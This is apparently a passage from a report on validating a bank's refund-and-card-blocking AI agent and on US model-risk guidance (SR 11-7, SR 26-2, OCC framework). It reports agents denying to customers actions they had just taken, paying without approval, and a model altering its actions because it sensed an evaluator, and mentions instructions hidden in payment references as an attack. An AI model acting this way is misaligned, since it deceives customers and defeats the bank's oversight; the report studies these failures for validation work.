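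Averaged over the four models, the share of cases handled correctly varied only from 87% to 92% across harnesses. But one model's share ranged from 82% to 94%, and it ranked first of the four in one harness and last in another. Another model's share barely changed. The evidence that harnesses affect models differently fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the exact rankings deserve little weight. Still, a vendor's benchmark score, obtained in the vendor's own harness, is a poor guide to how the bank's agent will behave, so the validators have to test the combination of model and harness that the bank will run.

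### Writing the test cases

The most informative cases lie just on either side of a rule. For refunds, the validators might write requests for €49 and €51, and a conversation about two €30 fees, each refundable on its own. Huyut tested a 14-day right to withdraw this way, using loans signed 13, 14 and 15 days earlier. The customers gave dates instead of day counts and pushed back when the right answer was no. Huyut also scored wrongful refusals separately, because an agent that refuses everything would otherwise look safe.

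Some test cases should require the agent to do something other than what the customer asked. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who has lost a wallet and wants to freeze a card, when the bank's policy for that card requires the agent to cancel it. Hsu and colleagues would also include cases with broken tools, out-of-date records and contradictory instructions.

The validators should report results for each type of case, because failures tend to cluster. In Huyut's experiment, the models were at least 93% correct on seven of the eleven groups of rules in four of the five harnesses. On the withdrawal right, they were only 67% to 71% correct in all five, mostly because they miscounted days. An overall score of about 90% would hide this weakness. Huyut used mid-sized models that a bank can run on its own computers, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so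 stronger models may count better.

### How many tests are enough

If the agent fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The validators can be 95% confident that *p* is below the value that would make this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 1,000 failures in the year's 100,000 conversations. The last column of the table assumes that two people score every test and each spends ten minutes on it.

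| Tests, all successful | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in 100,000 conversations | Scoring time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10,000 | 10 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 100 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 10,000 hours |

One failure in the 300 tests would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

These figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble real conversations, that the scorers notice every failure, and that the agent doesn't change afterwards. Often the tests aren't independent. If the 300 tests are 30 scenarios run ten times each, and the agent either always or never fails a given scenario, the bank effectively has 30 tests and a limit of about 10%.

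*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) shows how strongly results can depend on the scenario. Four recent models each attempted 50 simulated banking tasks eight times. They fully completed between 34% and 55% of attempts, depending on the model and the type of task. GPT-6.1 Sol achieved the highest rate, on the 25 tasks with a single set of instructions. If each attempt had an independent 55% chance of success, it would be expected to succeed all eight times on fewer than 1% of those tasks, but it did so on 8 of the 25. Repeating a test therefore shows whether the agent is consistent on that scenario, and finding its other failures requires new scenarios.

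The second assumption can fail more subtly when a model detects that it is being tested and responds to the test instead of the customer. During development of the same benchmark, a Gemini model split one customer credit into two because it reasoned that an evaluator would want to see two deposits. The customer lost nothing.

Long tasks need very reliable steps. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), assuming that steps fail independently and the agent never recovers from an error. Under the same assumptions, each step has to succeed about 99.95% of the time for 99% of tasks to succeed. If errors aren't independent, the success rate with 99% reliable steps could be as high as 99%, when the errors all fall in the same few conversations, or as low as 80%, when no conversation has more than one.

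The tasks in τ-Knowledge needed 9.5 tool calls on average, and the agent had to find the rules among about 700 documents. In March 2026 the best model completed 25.5% of tasks on a single attempt, and no model completed more than 13.4% of tasks four times in a row. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, has since listed a top score of 51.3% on τ³-Banking, a test based on the same work. Because scores are rising this fast, the bank should give little weight to published results for an older model.

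### Scoring the answers and checking the judge

Software can check whether the agent refunded €35 or blocked the right card. It can't easily check whether the agent gave the true reason for a refusal, or promised something the bank won't do. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also want validators to look for answers that are correct and complete but unacceptable in tone. People can judge all this, but at 20 minutes a conversation, the hours add up quickly. Many testers therefore give part of the work to a second language model, known as a judge. AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Management Institution x LatticeFlow AI* (2025) describes how outside testers assessed a wealth manager's research tool using a judge model, human reviewers and fixed rules.

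Drawing on their experience of validating generative AI for financial firms, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) warn in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* that judges may be biased toward longer answers, the first of two answers, or answers from a model in their own family. The remedies include swapping the order of the answers, rewarding concise answers and using judges from several vendors. Even then, several judges can agree because they all miss the same problem.

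The bank therefore needs people to score a sample of the same conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of regulated customer service, compared its judge with an expert on 120 conversations. The judge and the expert agreed on 88% of them, but the published rates imply that the expert failed 10 of the 33 conversations the judge passed, or nearly a third. The researchers had also used these conversations to refine the judge, so it may do worse on new ones.

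Once the bank knows how often its judge errs, it can correct for this. Suppose the judge flags a share *s* of the conversations that really failed and a share *f* of those that were fine. If it flags a share *r* overall, the true failure rate is:

(r − f) ÷ (s − f)

In the CXBench comparison, the judge flagged 83 of 93 failures and 4 of 27 good conversations, so *s* is 0.89 and *f* is 0.15. If the bank's judge had the same error rates and flagged 20% of conversations, only about 7% would really have failed. This estimate is fragile because *f* is based on only 27 good conversations and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.32. If *f* were 0.20, false flags would account for every flag. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) presents a correction of this kind, with confidence intervals and a method for choosing which answers people should score.

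It is sometimes right to drop a question when judges' answers don't match human scoring. Huyut asked two judges whether the agent had misdescribed the status of a customer's request and found almost no agreement with human scoring beyond chance, so Huyut does not interpret that measure.

Few banks seem to test this thoroughly. In ProSight's survey, 71% used human review to check AI, and 10% tested how often it made things up. *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely* reports that almost a third of banks have partly automated their testing of generative AI, but that few let a judge approve a system on its own.

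### Tools and permissions

Validators also have to check what the agent did, because the right result can follow from the wrong procedure. CXBench scores the two separately. In its banking tasks, agents reached the right result in 132 of 140 runs but also followed the required procedure in only 8 of them. An agent might, for example, file a customer's dispute correctly but omit a notice that US rules require. One missed item failed the whole run, and software engineers rather than lawyers checked how the researchers had turned regulations into tests, but the gap is still too large to ignore.

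The chat may also contradict the record of actions. In 26% of the 287 conversations in which Huyut's agents broke a rule, the agent denied to the customer an action it had just taken. Typically it cancelled a loan after the deadline and then said it could not cancel because the deadline had passed. The customer's scripted reply assumed a refusal and may have invited the denial, so the true share is uncertain. But anyone who checked only the chat would have recorded a correct refusal. The bank's validators should therefore compare each conversation with the log of refunds and card blocks.

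Refunds need particular care. In one Bank-World task, the agent had to credit a business for returned goods and charge it the processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, the models deducted the fees from the credits and then charged them again, which usually left the customer $344.20 short. In nine tasks that required approval for a payment, three of the four models sometimes paid without approval or paid the wrong amount, in 41 of 188 attempts that reached payment, while the fourth model never did either.

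A written instruction is therefore a weak control for the €50 limit. The bank should build the limit into the refund tool, so that the tool rejects a second €30 refund regardless of the model's output. A second copy of the model that checks each action also helps, but less reliably. In Huyut's experiment, this check cut rule-breaking from 9.6% to 6.4% of conversations without causing more wrongful refusals. It didn't help with the 14-day deadline, presumably because both copies made the same counting error.

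### Misuse

Some callers will try to cheat the agent. One might claim to be a customer's husband, ask for the same refund in ten separate conversations, or block an ex-partner's card out of spite. Another might hide instructions in the reference line of a payment, hoping the agent will read them when it looks up the account. Pai and Xian's *FraudBench* (2026) tests banking agents against fraudulent callers, and the agent may have to refuse or escalate to succeed. Tests like these can also expose gaps in the bank's rules. A limit of €50 per conversation won't stop someone who starts ten conversations, so the bank also needs a limit per customer.

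The 3 ÷ n rule doesn't apply to deliberate attacks. It treats conversations as random draws, but an attacker searches for one that works and then repeats it. A trick that works in one conversation out of 10,000 does negligible harm if customers only stumble on it, but it becomes expensive once someone posts it online. Validators should instead report which attacks they tried and how much effort they put in, and assume that some attacks they didn't think of will succeed. The most those attacks can cost the bank depends on the limits built into the agent's tools.

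### Limits on use, monitoring and retesting

The bank might start with 3,000 conversations and have an employee approve every refund and card block the agent proposes. This check only works if the employee reads the proposals. Hsu and colleagues suggest measuring how long employees take and how often they refuse, and planting wrong proposals to see whether they notice. According to WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls*, only one bank in five uses tools to monitor whether such human checks work.

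After the employee steps back, reviewers can read a random sample. If 0.5% of conversations go wrong and they read 200 a week, they have a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure that week. Reading about 600 would raise that to 95%. Complaints won't reveal every failure the reviewers miss, because a customer who receives an undeserved refund is unlikely to report it. The bank also needs complete records to sample from. WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models* found only one firm that keeps and reviews a full record of what people ask its generative AI and what it answers. About half keep logs but use them mainly for audits or investigations after something has gone wrong.

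Eventually the vendor will replace the model. Payzun and colleagues would treat a new model, prompt or tool as a controlled change and rerun the accepted cases, the known failures and the highest-risk scenarios. Using the same cases makes small differences easier to detect. When Huyut added a long but harmless customer history to the agent's instructions, rule-breaking rose from 9.6% to 11.1%. On matched cases, 11 conversations got worse and only 2 improved, which is unlikely to be chance. The same rise between two unrelated sets of about 600 conversations each could easily be chance.

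The earlier clean tests are weak evidence about the new model, so the bank can't add ten new tests to the 300 old ones and keep the 1% limit. It should also use the same judge for both versions, because otherwise it can't tell whether the agent changed or the scoring did.

### Time and staff

No known public survey reports how long banks take to validate a generative or agentic system, or how many systems are waiting. For the example agent, the table's assumptions give a rough estimate for scoring alone of 100 hours for 300 tests and 1,000 hours for 3,000, or about seven months of one person's work. A manager who settled for 300 tests would save 900 hours but allow a failure rate ten times as high.

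The data on staffing are better. RMA found in 2024 that banks with more than $250 billion in assets averaged 115 model validators and wanted 18 more. RMA's *Survey of Model Risk Management* (2023) found a median of two developers per validator. Deloitte's *EMEA Model Risk Management Survey 2025*, which covered 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa, found that three-quarters had assigned less than 5% of their validation staff to AI models. At a bank with 115 validators, that would be five people at most. Large banks in the Deloitte survey averaged 365 models of all kinds, excluding six that had more than 1,000.

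Validation work appears to be growing faster than the teams that do it. In McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI*, European banks reported more than 10% more validations than the year before, and about 80% expected more models to need validation in the next year. Only 4% had built dedicated tools for validating generative AI. *Model Risk Benchmarking*, a Risk.net study of 44 banks, found that model risk teams were taking on more AI work with flat resources. The nearest thing to evidence of a backlog comes from *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, in which banks worry about capacity because their scarce validators spend time on unimportant models. None of these sources links this strain to AI maturity rankings.

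Automation may relieve some of it. McKinsey, which advises banks on this, says automation can cut validation time by 30% to 50%, but doesn't explain how it arrived at the figure. In Deloitte's survey, 26% of banks said automation had greatly improved efficiency and 36% said it had made no difference. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* warns that comparing an AI agent with manual work credits the agent with gains that come from digital records and fixed tests. An agent can even get credit for repeating a discrepancy that an ordinary test has already reported. A bank that cuts validation staff based on such a comparison may cut too many.

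Many banks avoid the cost by not validating their AI systems. In ProSight's survey, 59% of respondents kept AI in a separate inventory from other models, and 42% said they never validated the AI systems listed in one. Most of these systems were probably not agents, since only 11% of institutions used agents.

### Whether to validate before launch

Some bankers argue that full validation before launch is the wrong standard for generative AI. "You cannot validate a foundation model," the head of AI at a large global bank told Risk.net in *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*. The article reports that most banks had skipped validation of Microsoft's Copilot by classifying it as a productivity tool, and that many in the industry saw validation as an obstacle. A better argument for the same position is that testing before launch can't be complete if analysts can't list an agent's dangerous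 scenarios in advance. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* argues that they generally can't, and Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that traditional validation happens at one moment. Delaying a launch also harms customers, such as those who wait on the phone to block a stolen card.

Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, accepts that foundation models are hard to validate in the traditional sense. Sharma would still validate each application before deployment, though less exhaustively than a conventional model, and add human review and other controls. The worked example supports this view, because the validators can test whether the agent refunds €60 when the limit is €50 even though they can't explain the vendor's model. Bank of America and Goldman Sachs were already validating generative AI by default, so validation is evidently feasible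 for a large bank.

A staged release can be part of validation. The pilot of 3,000 conversations would give the bank a failure rate for real customers, which invented test cases can't provide. An employee would stop most of the harm during the pilot. If the agent makes no wrong proposals, the highest plausible failure rate falls to 0.1%. The reviewers need to count everything the agent proposed, including what the employee rejected, or they will measure the employee's performance instead of the agent's. The FDIC and its fellow agencies already accept some use of conventional models before validation, with added controls.

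This reply defeats the demand for complete testing in advance, but it doesn't justify launching first and watching for complaints. Tests of permissions, privacy and known attacks should come before any customer uses the agent, because they take little effort to run and a pilot may never trigger the rare failures. A pilot is also only a test if the agent can fail it. An agent that fails in 1% of conversations has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 of them without a failure. If the launch team can restart the pilot after each failure, and makes up to ten attempts without fixing anything, the chance of a clean run rises to about 40%. Before each stage starts, the validators therefore have to set its length and the grounds for stopping it, and they need the authority to halt the release.

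## The US guidance: SR 11-7 and its 2026 replacement

A validator who wants to halt a release has a stronger case if the bank's supervisor has written that testing should come first. From 2011 to 2026, validators at American banks could cite SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC wrote after the financial crisis and the FDIC adopted in 2017. In April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which is less demanding and does not cover generative or agentic AI.

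### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the letter that introduced SR 11-7, defined a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into numerical estimates. The inputs could be opinions as long as the output was a number, so a scorecard that included a loan officer's view of a business plan counted as a model.

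It was unclear whether a chatbot counted as a model under SR 11-7. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group for retail banks, pointed out that a language model works by calculation, but the text it produces may not be a quantitative estimate. The OCC, however, had told its examiners in a 2021 handbook that AI tools could fall under the guidance. This uncertainty helps explain how most banks could classify Microsoft's Copilot as a productivity tool and skip validation.

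The agencies divided validation into three parts. In one, validators assess whether the model's design is conceptually sound. They read the developers' documents and evidence, question the main assumptions, compare the model with alternatives, and run extra tests where the evidence is limited. They do much of this work before the bank uses the model and return to it after any material change.

Ongoing monitoring starts when the model goes live. Validators check that its input data are still accurate and that only approved staff can alter its code. They also study overrides, cases where employees reject the model's output. If loan officers overrule a scorecard in 30% of cases and their decisions turn out better, the scorecard probably needs rebuilding.

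Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with what happened, for example through back-testing. When a bank adjusted a model, the agencies wanted it to test the old and new versions against the same real outcomes. If the new version did no better, the developers were expected to reconsider the change before replacing the old model.

The agencies also said that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators have the right incentives if they gain nothing from a model's approval, and the agencies suggested tying their pay to the quality of their reviews. Competence means enough technical skill to criticise the model and familiarity with the business that uses it. Influence comes from explicit authority, seniority and the support of top managers.

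### Which of these ranking pressure could weaken

The review of conceptual soundness is the part of validation that deadline pressure is most likely to weaken. A bank that wants to announce an agent before the next edition of the Evident index could save weeks by accepting the developers' evidence without running further tests.

Monitoring is easier to neglect. Once a system is live, the bank can announce it and assign the people who would monitor it to the next launch instead. The neglect may go unnoticed for months, until customers' behaviour changes or the vendor replaces the model.

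The index may help outcomes analysis a little, because a bank has to measure a result before publishing it. But banks mostly publish hours saved or costs cut, and rarely error rates.

Competence is the most exposed of the three things effective challenge depends on, because a bank may be able to move validators into AI development without losing Talent points in the ranking.

A bank could damage validators' incentives by basing part of their pay on the number of systems that reach customers, though no bank is known to do this. Validators' influence is the hardest to observe from outside. A head of validation probably finds it harder to stop a launch that the chief executive has already promised to investors, but that would be true even if Evident did not exist.

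### How the two texts compare

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | Any quantitative method that produces numerical estimates from data | Only "complex" methods; leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed-rule software |
| Size of bank | All banks, with less work for those that use few models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Independence | People with no stake in the result validate the model, or critically review the developers' own validation | Reviewers need enough independence to stay objective; rigour matters more than organisational structure |
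| Frequency | Review every model at least once a year | Depends on the model, with no fixed interval |
| Use before validation | When a lack of data or another limitation makes validation infeasible | In "certain circumstances", such as an urgent business need |
| Force | Guidance that tells banks what they "should" do | Guidance that describes sound practice; non-compliance brings no supervisory criticism |
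| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the scope |

The new definition lets a bank drop spreadsheets and simple decision rules from its model inventory, which could free validators for more important work. But the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) does not define "complex", so a manager who wants to avoid a review has some room to argue that a model is simple.

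The $30 billion threshold makes no difference to the American banks in the Evident index, which are all far larger. It matters more to a regional bank with, say, $20 billion in assets, although the agencies note that the guidance may still be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

The change on independence is subtler. The agencies still describe effective challenge as the work of people with expertise, independence and standing, and still warn of conflicts of interest between developers and validators. But they no longer mention pay or ask for validators with no stake in the result. SR 11-7 already allowed developers to do some of the validation, and told supervisors to judge independence by actions more than reporting lines. A bank with good validators therefore doesn't need to change anything, but the new text has less to stop a bank from merging its validation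 team into its AI development group.

The annual review under SR 11-7 could simply confirm that earlier validation work was still adequate, but it still took time. Large banks in Deloitte's survey averaged 365 models, so reviewing each one annually would mean about seven reviews a week. Under SR 26-2, a bank may just list an immaterial model and watch whether it becomes more important. That seems sensible for a model that forecasts branch footfall. A yearly review was probably too slow anyway for a system built on a vendor's language model, because the vendor may change the model several times a year.

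The agencies also dropped the instruction to withhold, restrict or reject a model with serious faults. That instruction had given validators considerable power. The agencies now describe validation as a way to find out whether corrective action "may be warranted".

### What non-compliance costs a bank

The agencies state that SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards and that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they add that they may still act against a violation of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

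The legal change is smaller than it seems. Guidance was never binding, and the footnote cites regulations the agencies had adopted years earlier on the role of guidance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That Act concerns which agency documents Congress can review and overturn, and a document can be a rule in that sense without binding any bank. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion column, nevertheless presents the conclusion as a sign that SR 11-7 carried full supervisory weight.

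In practice, banks treated SR 11-7 as more than advice. The Consumer Bankers Association wrote of its "requirements" and complained that examiners could raise concerns about a bank's model governance even if no model had caused harm. Under the new text, an examiner who finds that a bank skipped validation has to explain why this is unsafe or breaks a law. That is harder before anything has gone wrong, which is when validation is most useful. Citing risks from AI, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap other recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

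The wording of the two texts reflects the same shift. SR 11-7 uses "should" on almost every page to tell banks what to do. SR 26-2 mostly describes what sound practice "involves" or what banks "generally" do, and uses "should" only once, in the footnote on generative and agentic AI.

The two-task model illustrates how this might combine with ranking pressure. As before, *p* is the reward for visible deployment and *q* is the reward for validation, which includes avoiding an examiner's criticism. The table shows the case in which the two tasks compete (g = 0.5).

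| Change | p | q | Validation (b) | Fall in validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | – |
| Ranking raises the reward for deployment by 5% | 1.05 | 1 | 0.63 | 5% |
| Softer guidance lowers the reward for validation by 10% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 20% |
| Both | 1.05 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 25% |

The percentages are invented, and nobody has measured how much SR 26-2 changed the reward for validation. Still, the example shows that a modest change in supervision could matter more than the ranking. SR 26-2 also makes the ranking's effect harder to measure after April 2026, because validation at American banks might decline for reasons unrelated to Evident.

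### Could a place in a ranking be an urgent business need?

The FDIC and the other agencies still write that validation "generally occurs prior to a model's first use", but they allow exceptions, such as for "an urgent business need". A bank that uses a model before validating it should pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them, and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

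The 2011 text that the FDIC adopted already allowed banks to use a model before validating it when validation was not feasible, mainly because the data did not exist yet. For example, a bank that launches a new type of loan can't back-test its default model until some borrowers have had time to default. In such cases, the bank had to document the problem and report it to senior management. Risk-control staff could also grant temporary exceptions, with a deadline.

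SR 26-2 adds a different kind of reason, urgent business need, which can arise even when the validators have all the data they need and could finish in six weeks. The agencies don't define "urgent", say who decides, or set a deadline for completing the validation.

Three hypothetical banks could all claim the exception for a new model:

- **Bank A** is losing $2 million a week to a new kind of payment scam. Waiting six weeks to validate a model that detects most of it would cost nearly $12 million.
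- **Bank B** has a competitor that approves small-business loans in an hour. It is losing customers and wants to use a faster credit model now.
- **Bank C** wants to announce a new credit model in time for the next AI maturity ranking.

Bank A has a strong case because delay causes a loss it can estimate, and its customers also benefit from speed. Bank B's loss is also real, but its case is weaker because an unvalidated credit model could easily cost more than the customers are worth. Bank C's need is not urgent, because the ranking comes out every year and one more announcement would barely move the score.

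Nothing in the text rules out Bank C's claim, though. A manager there could even cite the introduction, in which the agencies call continued use of models "essential to maintaining the competitiveness of banking organizations". But the agencies wrote that circumstances may "necessitate" early use, and the better reading is that a ranking does not, because nothing forces a bank to meet its timetable. If the bank went ahead anyway, departing from the guidance would not by itself bring criticism. No bank is publicly known to have used its rank as a reason for early launch, and a manager with that motive would probably give a reason closer to Bank B's on the form.

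A bank can close this gap in its own policy. It could require whoever requests early use to estimate what each week of delay would cost, and require the head of validation to agree. It could also withdraw the model automatically if validation is not complete by a set date. Bank A could easily meet these conditions, but Bank C would struggle to estimate the cost of delay.

The exception applies only to models the guidance covers. A bank doesn't need it to launch a generative assistant or an agent early, because the agencies don't ask banks to validate those systems before first use.

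### The footnote on generative and agentic AI

A footnote to the agencies' definition of a model excludes generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving." The agencies add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any system the guidance doesn't cover. The guidance still applies to other AI models, so it covers a machine-learning model that predicts defaults but not a generative chatbot that explains a refusal to the customer.

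SR 11-7 had a comparable footnote about qualitative approaches that did not meet the definition of a model. The agencies wanted banks to apply "a rigorous control process" to those approaches. In the 2026 guidance, they ask for "appropriate governance and controls" and let each bank decide what is appropriate. The OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for these systems in November.

Many systems combine both kinds of AI. Suppose a language model reads applicants' payslips and passes their income to a credit scorecard. The guidance covers the scorecard but not the language model. The scorecard's validators still have to consider the quality of its inputs, so a careful review should catch a language model that misreads 2% of payslips. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), another opinion column, says auditors already follow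 data from generative tools through credit models and into the reserves that a bank sets aside for expected losses.

This indirect protection does not cover systems whose output goes straight to a customer or agents that act by themselves. The customer-service agent that refunds fees and blocks cards passes no data to a conventional model, so no one would examine it by this route. Customer-service systems are also among the easiest to announce. If ranking pressure speeds up launches, it will therefore probably affect many systems for which the guidance gives validators no support.

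### The case for the change

The industry complained mainly that the old guidance slowed the adoption of useful, low-risk AI. In its letter to the White House six months before the change, the Consumer Bankers Association argued that banks delayed or avoided some tools because they did not know how much review was expected. It said that independent review became more burdensome as the number of models grew, especially for the simplest models. It also said that banks struggled to get technical information from large AI vendors, and that competitors without a bank charter did not face the same scrutiny.

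The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, warned that outdated frameworks were delaying tools for fraud detection and cybersecurity, and called for "modernization of legacy model risk frameworks" (FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*). It had sounded less worried a few years earlier, when it called AI "a technology like any other" in its reply to the agencies' request for information about AI (Bank Policy Institute, 2022).

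These complaints are plausible. Few people would want validators to spend as long on a tool that summarises meetings as on a mortgage model. But both groups represent banks that would save money under lighter guidance, and the Consumer Bankers Association's discussion of model risk gives no figures on how long the delays lasted or how many projects they stopped. SR 11-7 already told banks to match the rigour of validation to a model's complexity and materiality, so part of the problem may have been how examiners and cautious compliance staff applied it. The association partly took this view, calling the guidance an effective foundation and asking the agencies to clarify it.

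The June column in American Banker argues that banks also take a risk when they don't use a model. Attackers can use AI to find weaknesses in a bank's software without validating anything first. A bank that delays its own defensive tools until it completes a review designed for credit models may end up less safe. The column adds that full validation before launch is "nearly impossible" for systems that vendors keep updating and that staff apply to new tasks.

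The argument about defence is strong for cybersecurity and fraud, where delay helps criminals. It is much weaker for a sales assistant or a customer-service agent, where delay mostly means the bank keeps its existing service for a few more weeks. Even if full validation is impossible, a bank can still test an agent's specific limits, as in the customer-service example.

The speed of change is a better reason to leave out detailed methods than to leave out principles. A rule about how many test cases a chatbot needs would soon be out of date. Advice to have independent people test a system before customers rely on it is likely to remain useful, and SR 26-2 consists almost entirely of such general advice. Since the agencies would not have criticised banks for ignoring the guidance, extending it to generative AI would have imposed few formal obligations.

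### The case against

Critics mostly accept that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for language models. The American Banker column that cites the GAO argues that the agencies were right to remove it for that reason, but that failing to replace it is dangerous. It notes that SR 11-7 relied on each model having a named owner and an independent validator. When several agents pass work to one another, an error can spread through all of them, and it becomes unclear who is responsible.

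The column's figures are less persuasive than this argument. It reports that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021, so a large percentage increase was almost inevitable. It also cites a Deloitte survey in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years and 21% had a mature way of governing them. The survey covered companies in general, and banks may be better prepared because they have validated models for decades.

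Its point about insurance could reduce the worry. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and vendors often cap their own liability at a year's fees. A bank whose agent harms customers may therefore have to pay most of the cost itself, which gives it a reason to test the agent whether or not the guidance covers it. That incentive is strongest for harm that customers notice and can prove, and weak for small errors spread over thousands of accounts.

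State attorneys general have also objected. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts the federal agencies, which spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, with the attorneys general, who want Congress to do the opposite. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) takes a middle position, arguing that the guidance did not set rules for AI but that examiners already have some tools for making sure these systems operate safely.

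The exclusion may matter most inside the bank. A head of validation who objects to a launch can no longer show the launch team federal guidance that covers the system. Good banks will have written their own policy, and many will have extended their old one to agents. But executives can change a bank's policy when it becomes inconvenient, which they could not do with SR 11-7. The Consumer Bankers Association, which supported the new approach, had asked for clear and consistent expectations, including publications specifically about AI, and for the same framework to cover non-banks. The April guidance gave the association's members more freedom but met neither request.

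This makes the claim's fourth step, that supervision does not correct the problem, more plausible for American banks than it was before April 2026. It does not prove this step, because examiners can still act on unsafe practices without guidance about models.

### The promised request for information

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance, but they planned to issue a request for information about both "in the near future", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance. A request for information is a public list of questions that an agency uses to gather evidence before it decides what to do. FINOS's *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026), a blog post from an open-source software foundation for finance, therefore presented the exclusion as an opportunity for banks to influence what comes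 next.

The agencies do not appear to have issued it. On 9 July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described it as planned, and there was no public sign of it by early December, more than seven months after the promise. In November the agencies extended the comment period for proposed guidance on how banks manage outside suppliers, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). That guidance could affect how banks deal with AI vendors, but it is a separate project.

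The questions are therefore unknown. The OCC bulletin gives only their subject, which is model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. Even if the request appeared soon, the agencies would need time to collect answers and then to draft any guidance they decided to write. Banks are announcing new AI systems much faster than the agencies could complete that process.

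The agencies could also use the request to ask each bank how many generative and agentic systems it put into use before completing validation, who approved the early use, and what the urgent need was. If they published the totals, outsiders could see for the first time how often banks launch AI before they finish validating it.

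## How US examiners inspect AI that the guidance leaves out

Until the agencies write guidance for generative and agentic AI, the main federal check on these systems is the bank examination. A supervisor's examiners read a bank's records, question its staff and press it to fix problems. Whether supervision corrects weak validation, the fourth step of the claim, depends on what examiners ask about AI and what they can do if they find the answers inadequate.

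### A framework addressed to examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) is the fullest public guide to what federal examiners may look for. The agency published it on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54, signed by James Gallagher, its chief national bank examiner. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything it used to call artificial intelligence, along with the technology's promise and potential, so the term covers even an ordinary customer chatbot.

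The OCC wrote the framework with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text. Examiners can already use it, though the OCC expects to revise it regularly. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework sets no new expectations or enforceable standards, and banks don't have to use it to assess their own AI. Its 16 components, which include testing and vendor risk, mostly describe what a bank "may" or "could" do.

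The framework deals mainly with generative and agentic AI, because SR 26-2 already covers other models. The OCC has told banks what sound practice looks like for a credit scorecard, but it has told only its examiners what to consider for an AI agent. Banks can still read the framework, and law firm Morrison Foerster's client note, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), presents it as insight into how examiners may think. A head of validation could therefore warn a launch team that an examiner may ask for the test results, though this is a weaker argument than SR 11-7 used to provide.

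### How risky is an agent that can move money?

Suppose an American bank runs the customer-service agent from the earlier example, with a $50 refund limit. The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers. The OCC suggests classifying a system by the harm it could do, how much agency the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, with less weight on how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

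Morrison Foerster lists nine factors a bank could consider. The table applies them to the refund agent and to an assistant that drafts internal memos. The entries are illustrative judgements.

| Factor | Refund agent | Drafting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a decision | A customer loses the use of a card or gets the wrong refund | An employee reads a poor draft |
| Reversibility | Staff can unblock the card, but the customer's payment has already failed | The employee deletes the draft |
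| Customer and financial impact | Up to $50 in each of 100,000 conversations a year | Indirect |
| Autonomy | Acts alone within its limits | A person decides what to use |
| Data sensitivity | Account and card records | Whatever staff paste in |
| Explainability | The bank can't see inside the vendor's model | The same |
| Provenance | Outside vendor | The same |
| Permission scope | Can refund fees and block cards | Can't act |
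| Interdependencies | Relies on the identity check, card system and refund tool | Few |

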